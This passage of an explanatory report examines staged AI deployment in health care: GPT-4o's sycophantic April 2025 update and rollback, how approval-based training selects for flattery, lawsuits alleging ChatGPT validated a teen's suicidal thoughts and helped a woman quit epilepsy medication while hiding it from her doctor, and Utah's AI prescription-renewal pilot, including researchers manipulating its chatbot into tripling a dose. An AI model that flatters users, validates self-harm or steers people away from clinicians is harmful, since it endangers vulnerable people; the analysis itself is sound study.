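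Vignettes are good for finding specific faults to fix, such as those in the asthma answers and the crisis alerts. They are much less useful for estimating how often a product fails, because the measured failure rate depends on which cases the researchers choose and how they score the answers.

Connecting medical records to ChatGPT, or encouraging more people to rely on it, requires evidence that people end up better off than they would have been otherwise. Only a comparison like the Oxford one can provide that evidence. OpenAI could have used its waiting list to run one, by admitting applicants at random and later asking everyone who had agreed to take part whether they had put off care they needed.

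Suppose that 1 percent of people without access to ChatGPT delay needed care over six months, and that access lowers the share to 0.8 percent. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, OpenAI would need about 35,000 people in each group to detect the difference. That would be a very large trial for a network of 16 clinics, but ChatGPT gets health questions from 300 million people a week.

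## GPT-4o: a harmful update, its withdrawal and users in distress

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. This fault is called sycophancy, telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them. One simple test is to describe the same quarrel to a model twice, once from each side, and see whether it agrees with the writer both times.

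Flattery is more dangerous for a person in a manic episode who asks whether to give away their savings than for someone drafting a wedding speech. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and it acknowledges a risk to mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

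### What changed in training

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. For each update, the company trains the model on examples of good replies and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

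The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

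To illustrate with invented scores, suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If users' scores count for 20 percent of the total, the candid reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the main signal still scores the candid reply higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

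### Good results from the wrong tests

OpenAI ran its usual checks on the update before release. The results of its automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

Some of the experts who tried the model by hand told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style, and no hands-on tester explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked replies to questions about suicide and health.

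The numbers for the update were favourable, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI chose to release it because users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the fault was not rare enough for a small trial to miss by chance. Users in the trial were presumably meeting it all the time, but OpenAI was measuring whether they liked the model, which was the wrong question. Adding users would only have made that measurement more precise.

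### The rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

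OpenAI could correct the fault this quickly because GPT-4o ran on its own servers. But the company had expanded the update from a small trial to all of its users in two days. People noticed the fault within a weekend, so four days at a stage covering 1 percent of users, or about five million people, would probably have revealed it and spared the other 99 percent.

OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Its account of the episode concludes that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised several changes to its release process:

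- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a launch even if A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Hands-on testers' impressions count for more in the final decision.
- Even minor updates come with an announcement and a list of known limitations.

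The first change addresses the actual mistake, because it lets a tester's doubts outweigh a favourable metric. It still works only if someone is willing to hold back a model that users like.

### How approval shapes the next model

People usually press thumbs-up after reading a reply but before acting on it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may be delighted with an encouraging answer and regret leaving six months later, but the rating records only their first reaction. User approval is therefore a process measure, and it can move in the opposite direction from the outcome.

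The effect can grow from one model to the next. Suppose half of a model's replies are candid and half are flattering, and users approve of 50 percent of the candid replies and 60 percent of the flattering ones. If a developer trains the next model to imitate only the approved replies, 55 percent of the replies it learns from are flattering. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. After five rounds, 71 percent of replies are flattering, and after ten rounds, 86 percent.

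In this invented example, the model becomes a flatterer without anyone intending it, because flattering responses get modestly more approval and the developer keeps selecting for approval.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) formally analyses this kind of selection. It uses "iterative deployment" to mean a specific cycle in which people use a model, keep the outputs they like and share them online, and a developer trains the next model on text that includes those outputs. This already happens to some extent. GPT-3.5's training data included web text that people had written with GPT-3 and chosen to publish.

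Their main theoretical result is that training on selected outputs is a form of reinforcement learning, even if the developer never writes down a reward. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, changes a model in the direction

(1/N) × Σ Rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here N is the number of outputs, π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives output yᵢ to prompt xᵢ, ∇ is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and Rᵢ is the reward. If Rᵢ is 1 for outputs that people keep and 0 for those they discard, the discarded ones drop out of the sum. The sum then pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training on the kept outputs, apart from a scaling factor. Choosing which outputs to keep therefore has the same effect as rewarding them.

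Corrêa and colleagues tested the cycle on three kinds of planning puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks, directing rovers on Mars, and pushing boxes around a warehouse. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 tasks of each kind. A program checked the answers and kept only valid plans, choosing the shortest when a task had several. The researchers then trained the model on these plans and repeated the process. After five rounds, the model solved almost three times as many block and box puzzles as at the start, and five times as many rover puzzles.

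They also ran the block puzzles without discarding anything, to find out how much of this came from selection. The model went from solving 52 tasks to solving 79, compared with 154 when the program removed invalid plans. The version with selection used only 356 examples in its last round, compared with 4,017 for the other.

The experiment did not involve flattery, and its checking program was always right about whether a plan worked. Users have no such program for advice about their lives. But the mathematics is the same whatever people select for, so a model can become better at pleasing users in the same way that this one became better at puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the hidden reward may conflict with safety training and that biases in selection may accumulate over generations.

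OpenAI had chosen the reward signal for the April 2025 update, so it could reduce or remove that signal. Selection is harder to control when people choose which model outputs to post online and later models train on them, because a developer may not know which passages came from a model or why someone published them. A rollback restores the old model, but the flattering replies that people copied and posted stay online, where the next model can learn from them.

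### Counting users in distress

OpenAI learned from the episode that many people now came to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common a year earlier and that the company had not made a priority. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. It also reported results for an improved version of GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o as the default.

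ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, as Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, pointed out. The numbers of people below assume exactly 800 million, and some people belong in more than one row:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People each week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
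| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These are rough estimates. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 400,000 users a week are planning suicide and a detector finds 80 percent of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.11 percent of everyone else, it will flag 1.2 million people, of whom only 320,000 are planning suicide. A detector that misses many cases would instead make the estimate too low. OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimates.

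The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. People were in crisis before chatbots existed, and some may have found help because ChatGPT gave them the number of a crisis line. But the figures do show that such conversations were too common for OpenAI to treat as rare exceptions.

The company said that more than 170 mental health clinicians had helped it improve the model. They wrote ideal replies, rated real ones and advised on guidelines for what ChatGPT should do. OpenAI then measured how often replies fell short of those guidelines in three ways:

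| Type of conversation | Fall in poor replies in live use | Fall in poor replies as judged by clinicians | Automated test: replies meeting the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The columns have different baselines. The live and automated figures compare the new GPT-5 with the version OpenAI released in August. The clinicians, who reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

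That makes the clinicians' smaller figures puzzling. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, the share of poor replies fell by 89 percent, from 73 percent to 8 percent. If GPT-4o was worse than the August version of GPT-5, clinicians comparing the new model with GPT-4o should have seen an even larger improvement, but they saw only 39 percent. One possible explanation is that OpenAI trained the new model to follow the same guidelines that its automated graders apply, while clinicians also noticed other faults. OpenAI had also picked test conversations likely to produce bad replies, which may exaggerate the improvement, as with HealthBench Hard.

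The clinicians' result is the most believable of the three, though the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of replies. The result is good evidence that the new model answers better than GPT-4o. But all three results measure the model's replies, and OpenAI reported nothing about what happened to the people in these conversations.

OpenAI was also late in building the tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that when the company launched GPT-5 in August, it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. It deployed the improved model on 3 October, more than five months after the rollback, and only then added emotional reliance and emergencies such as psychosis to its standard tests for future releases.

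### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users objected. Some had built their work around the older model, and others missed its warmth or felt they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI had reasons to bring the model back. Adults had chosen it and were paying for it, and losing it overnight could hurt someone who had come to depend on it. Still, OpenAI was again relying on the preferences of people who liked GPT-4o, three months after concluding that such preferences could mislead it. The users most attached to the model were the most likely to protest, and may also have been the most likely to come to harm.

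The October results gave OpenAI a stronger reason to withdraw GPT-4o. They showed the new model giving 39 to 52 percent fewer poor replies in difficult conversations, which means GPT-4o gave about 1.6 to 2.1 times as many. When OpenAI published the results, it was already moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which may have reduced the risk. But it kept offering GPT-4o to subscribers for another three and a half months.

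OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only about 0.1 percent of users were still choosing the model on a given day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably several hundred thousand people. OpenAI also said that protests from users who liked GPT-4o had influenced the personality of its later models.

### The lawsuits

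Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and offered to draft a suicide note (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages as self-harm content. The family argues that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material and could have blocked these conversations too (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

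OpenAI expressed sympathy and said that ChatGPT directs people to crisis lines. On the day the family sued, it also acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. In its answer to the court that November, OpenAI denied causing the death. It argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

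Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the version that OpenAI restored on 28 April was close to the one he had been using, and may have been the same. If his parents' account is right, the rollback replaced an especially bad version of GPT-4o with one that was still dangerous.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon who had epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued on 27 October, alleging that GPT-4o helped her stop taking lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), Amazon was eliminating her job, and she worried that the drug affected her speech in interviews. Her parents say ChatGPT gave her a plan that began on 16 January and cut her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days. They also say it advised her not to tell her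 doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test.

The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the complaint, Wan's blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, below the laboratory's normal treatment range of 3 to 14. Her parents allege that stopping the drug contributed to her death, but no court has yet ruled on that claim.

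The plan took longer than the two-week minimum that the drug's US label recommends for reducing the dose, so its speed was not obviously the problem. The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT helped Wan stop a drug that was working and kept her away from the doctors who could have objected. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* recounts that the New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages and found that she had raised concerns about the process at least 158 times and that ChatGPT repeatedly reassured her. In her last message, on 11 February, she mentioned a pain in her head, which the chatbot reportedly described as "not dangerous". She died on or about the next day, just before OpenAI retired the model.

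OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. Her parents argue that OpenAI should have stopped ChatGPT from giving any medical advice. A total ban would also take away good answers from the hundreds of millions of people who ask ChatGPT about their health. A narrower rule could stop it from planning how someone should come off a prescribed drug without a doctor, or from helping them hide this from their doctor.

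A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, at the end of January 2026 (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the litigation could last for years.

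Eight US states brought their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety and using sycophancy to keep people engaged. The states also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing, which directly challenges how OpenAI practises iterative deployment.

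A central question in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If the court rules that it is a product, the families could win under strict liability by proving that a defect caused harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. The company would then bear more of the cost of faults it discovers only after release. Acemoglu and Lensman's model implies that a firm has less reason to release too early when it must pay for more of the damage.

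### How well the feedback loop worked

OpenAI corrected the April update quickly because the fault was obvious to ordinary users, who complained about it in public. Harm to people in crisis was much harder to see, because someone with a delusion may be pleased when a chatbot confirms it, and someone who has died cannot give feedback. Anyone who measured only how much people used ChatGPT would have mistaken Wan's 270,000 messages for enthusiasm.

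OpenAI had to look for this kind of harm deliberately, with clinicians and tests designed for it. It published its first estimates 17 months after GPT-4o's launch and two months after Raine's parents sued. The lawsuit may have hastened the work, though OpenAI had already identified emotional reliance as a concern in its account of the April update. Once it had tests, it improved the default model considerably by its own measures. It was slower to act on what the results implied about GPT-4o, which stayed available to the people who had asked to keep it.

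Later users got a safer model, while those who talked to GPT-4o during a crisis bore the risk. Most of them did not know that OpenAI was still learning how to handle such conversations. Van de Poel's conditions would have required OpenAI to tell them and to give vulnerable users extra protection from the start. OpenAI could have done some of this at little expense in 2024, for example by asking clinicians to review long conversations before release.

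The problem may also have outlasted GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired the model. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when his son asked whether he should kill himself. If that is what happened, a newer model failed in much the same way. After another suit, over a teenager's fatal overdose, OpenAI announced training to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that build up over time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose*. OpenAI had already acknowledged that long conversations were a weakness on the day Raine's parents sued.

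## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In Utah, an AI system run by the US health company Doctronic decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions for drugs they already take, whereas ChatGPT can only advise people about their medicines. For now, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Doctronic's agreement with the state allows it to later send renewals to pharmacies before physicians review them, and eventually to have physicians review only a sample. This is staged release by autonomy, because each stage lets the system do more without a person.

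### A temporary exemption from the rules

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a regulatory sandbox, in which a government exempts a company from particular rules for a limited time and supervises the results. Companies in any industry can apply. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that exemptions last one to three years. Arizona and Texas also have AI sandboxes, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

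Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026, after signing the contract with Doctronic the previous October. The contract, which appears in *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. During that time, Utah's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting an unlicensed AI authorise renewals, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber.

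Privacy law still applies, and injured patients can still sue. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, so the state can stop the system quickly, though this would not undo any harm from pills patients have already taken. Utah cannot waive federal law, but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

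The exemption covers about 190 common drugs, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants and birth control pills. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The exemption also excludes injections and short courses of antibiotics. After a limited number of renewals, a patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

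Doctronic's application relied heavily on one study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, whose authors included the company's two founders. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of visits, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent. But the study provided little evidence about how well the AI would handle the renewals Utah was about to permit, because urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a drug someone has taken for months or years is still right for them.

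### From identity check to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in a rural county is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and has no refills left. She opens a free Doctronic account and learns from the site that she is dealing with an AI and how she can complain to the state. An outside company verifies her identity. She photographs the label on her pill bottle, and the software checks that the name matches hers.

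The system then looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.

The system compares the patient's answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah. She can ask for a physician at any point. Once approved, the renewal goes to her chosen pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The service costs $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note on the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore.

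These checks can confirm who the patient is and which drug she takes, but they are less reliable at detecting changes in her health. If she does not mention that she is pregnant, or does not know that her kidneys are failing, a pill bottle and a dispensing record may not reveal it.

### Three phases of physician review

The agreement sets out the phases as follows:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
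|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Physicians also handle escalated cases in every phase.

Some accounts differ from the signed agreement. Dinsmore and a state spokesperson describe Phase 1 as the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but under the agreement it covers the first 250 patients in total. Boyd can amend the plan in writing, so the state may have adopted the stricter count later. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10 percent of cases in Phase 2, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

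The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety", as well as reach 250 patients, before starting Phase 2. The contract lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for passing. The state could therefore decide what counts as safe enough after seeing the results.

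### What 250 reviews can rule out

By the rule of three, if 250 reviews turned up no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. The bound is looser for recommendations to renew, which are the decisions that matter most, because there are fewer of them. If the AI recommends renewal for 72 percent of patients, as it did in the early results, 250 patients would include about 180 such recommendations. Even with no serious errors among those, the rate could be as high as 1.7 percent.

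Counting reviews by drug class would make a big difference for the riskier drugs. Suppose ten of the 250 patients take blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. If physicians found no serious errors in those ten reviews, the serious error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26 percent. With a separate count for each class, physicians would review 250 blood thinner renewals before any went out unchecked, and if they found no serious errors, the upper bound would fall to 1.2 percent.

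If Phase 2 also went perfectly, the overall bound would fall to about 0.24 percent across 1,250 patients. But a patient could take the wrong drug before anyone reviewed the decision. In its letter, the state promises review "soon after" the AI issues a prescription, but the contract sets no deadline. A review the next morning could prevent most of the harm from a bad 90-day renewal, while one a month later might prevent much less.

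Rare faults would take longer to find in Phase 3. If Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals a month and made a serious error in one of every 1,000, about ten patients a month would get a faulty renewal. A random check of 5 percent of that month's renewals would have a 39 percent chance of including at least one faulty renewal, and a check of 10 percent would have a 63 percent chance. Doctronic could improve those odds by checking more of the renewals for risky drugs and fewer of those for vitamins.

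### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main percentages from the state's data sheet, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (72%) | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
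| Recommend renewal | More information needed | 65 |
| Escalate (28%) | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

Both of the figures that have circulated for physicians' approval, 91 and 97 percent, come from the data sheet. The first physician to review a recommended renewal judged it appropriate in 91 percent of cases. In the other 9 percent, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician judged renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all cases.

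The 91 percent figure better reflects how the AI compares with a single physician. A second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the approval rate. A second review of the approved renewals might have found some that the first physician should have questioned. Both figures measure whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something important, the reviewer might not have known about it.

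All the reviewers were physicians employed by Doctronic, which needs good results to reach the next phase. They were also judging decisions the AI had already made, which may have made them more likely to agree. A better test would have outside physicians decide each case before seeing the AI's answer. By August, Utah had started an independent review, but the published results still came only from Doctronic's physicians.

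About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In cases where its physicians had disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. These results are reassuring about the AI and physicians working together, but they show less about what would happen without the physicians, who could stop a bad renewal before it reached a patient.

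Outside security researchers got Doctronic's public chatbot to triple a patient's dose of pain medication and to recommend methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). They also said the flaws persisted after they had told the company. The Utah system has some separate safeguards, including a block on controlled substances, and the state concluded that typical users were unlikely to come to harm. But when a system can issue prescriptions, less typical users are a concern too, because someone may try to trick it into supplying a drug that is unsafe for them.

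Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious. This would help patients who now wait unnecessarily for a physician, but the system would then differ from the one physicians had reviewed. The contract allows for regular updates and does not require Doctronic to return to Phase 1 after a major one. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, has warned of such "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool significantly with less scrutiny than it got at first. The state's AI office wrote that it was not rushing to make the system less cautious.

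### How much patients might gain

Missing doses of a long-term medicine can do serious harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. If both figures are right, that difficulty contributes to about 37,500 deaths a year nationally, or roughly 375 in Utah, which has about 1 percent of the population.

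AI renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Pavelle includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and an easier renewal doesn't make the drug cheaper. People who miss doses may also be sicker or poorer than those who take every pill, so some of the deaths in the original estimate may have causes other than missed medication.

The case that AI renewals improve access is stronger. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and about 22 percent of the state's adults have no primary care provider. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic's own video visits cost $39, nearly ten times as much as an AI renewal.

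Even without AI renewal, patients whose prescriptions run out can sometimes get their medicine. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or for the amount last dispensed. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) notes that Doctronic's process may exclude people who are less comfortable with technology. The process also does not solve the problem for someone who discovers at the pharmacy that a prescription has run out.

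After three months, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. It had heard anecdotes about patients who valued help in several languages or at any hour. Pavelle later described repeat use as "off the charts". This suggests that people find the service convenient, but it doesn't show that they miss fewer doses.

Most measures of benefit are due in the later phases. In Phase 3, the contract adds patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, both process measures. The January announcement also included a promise to track adherence, safety and cost. Dispensing records could show whether Doctronic's patients go fewer days without medicine than similar patients who renew in other ways. But people who seek out an AI service may be unusually organised, so it would be better to offer the service first to randomly chosen patients at a few clinics.

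### The licensing board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended on 20 April that the state suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They said the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Doctronic had described the pilot in its plan as a chance for the state medical board to learn from experience, and had promised to share the results with the board.

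The board objected on medical grounds that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a physician may need to change the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer works. The board warned that without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

The state replied the next day that it would not suspend the pilot. It said that physicians were reviewing every renewal, that it could cancel the agreement if Doctronic missed safety benchmarks, and that several medical professionals had suggested changes before the launch. It invited the board to examine the results and future proposals. It also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

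This was a good defence of Phase 1, but it did not answer the board's objection to the later phases. The state called the pilot safe mainly because physicians reviewed the renewals. In Phase 2, they would no longer do so before a renewal was issued, when they could still stop a bad one. The board could have accepted Phase 1 and asked the state not to go further without its agreement. Suspending the pilot while physicians were still there to catch mistakes would have stopped the collection of evidence about whether the board was right.

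Others sided with the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported a suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board unanimously ratified its letter in a public meeting on 21 May. Its *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for a joint session in June record James Sutton, one of the signatories, as saying that the discussion had started with how to do this rather than whether to do it. By August the board and the AI office had set up a working group.

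### Access to full health records

Critics also objected that the AI could renew a drug without the patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show what a pharmacy dispensed, but a clinic's record may also show falling kidney function, low blood pressure, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a specialist's decision to stop the drug.

In its May memorandum, the AI office pointed out that other prescribers often lack full records too. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and clinicians covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each one. In its view, requiring full records would hold the AI to a higher standard than several existing services. But it conceded that records matter most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

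The office compared three policies:

- **Require records.** Doctronic could renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's record or, failing that, if the patient agreed to a free video appointment.
- **Encourage records.** Doctronic would recommend one of those steps and note why a patient declined.
- **Change nothing.**

The office recommended the second option, arguing that a strict rule could shut out people with no regular provider, who may benefit most from the service. But under the first option, those people could still qualify by agreeing to the free appointment, and only those who refused it or could not manage it would lose access. The 22 percent of adults without a primary care provider is therefore a poor estimate of how many people the rule would exclude.

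The office also argued that full records would add little because the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It contradicted this in the same memorandum by proposing that current laboratory results be on file for patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and that those taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test.

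A better compromise would be to require records, or at least recent test results, only for drugs where a hidden change could be dangerous. The office took a step toward this by proposing, for the three blood thinners, questions about bleeding before every refill, a first supply of only 30 days, and a physician visit after about 90 days. It also proposed banning AI renewals of short, tapering courses of steroids.

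It asked Doctronic to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* had counted 192 drugs on the list, and Fierce Healthcare counted 191 in August. Slides that officials prepared for the board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, confirm that one drug came off the list and that the state had improved the health record requirements.

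The memorandum also dealt with who pays for harm. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot. The state's slides list updated terms among the improvements.

Several of these changes made the pilot safer, but not all of them came from using the system. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about flecainide, blood thinners and steroids after looking at the drug list. They could have reviewed the list before the launch, without putting any patients at risk.

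### Expansion before the first results are settled

The Doctronic pilot was still in Phase 1 in August 2026, seven months after its launch. A physician must approve each renewal until Phase 2, although Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* states that this is not needed. The original 12-month term ended in October, so the pilot can continue only under the one extension the contract allows.

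*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's programme had grown to include pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state had also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can issue first prescriptions, including for acne, according to Lund (2026) in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*. With a renewal, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it without serious trouble. An AI that writes a first prescription has none of that history. Nolla will also proceed in three stages, but the state can learn little from Doctronic's results about how often an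 AI will choose the wrong drug.

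## Medical device rules: trials first and changes approved in advance

Utah let Doctronic start renewing prescriptions and is using the results to decide how much to trust it. Medical device law requires evidence earlier. To sell a device in the United States, a company usually has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before patients use it, and again before making a significant change.

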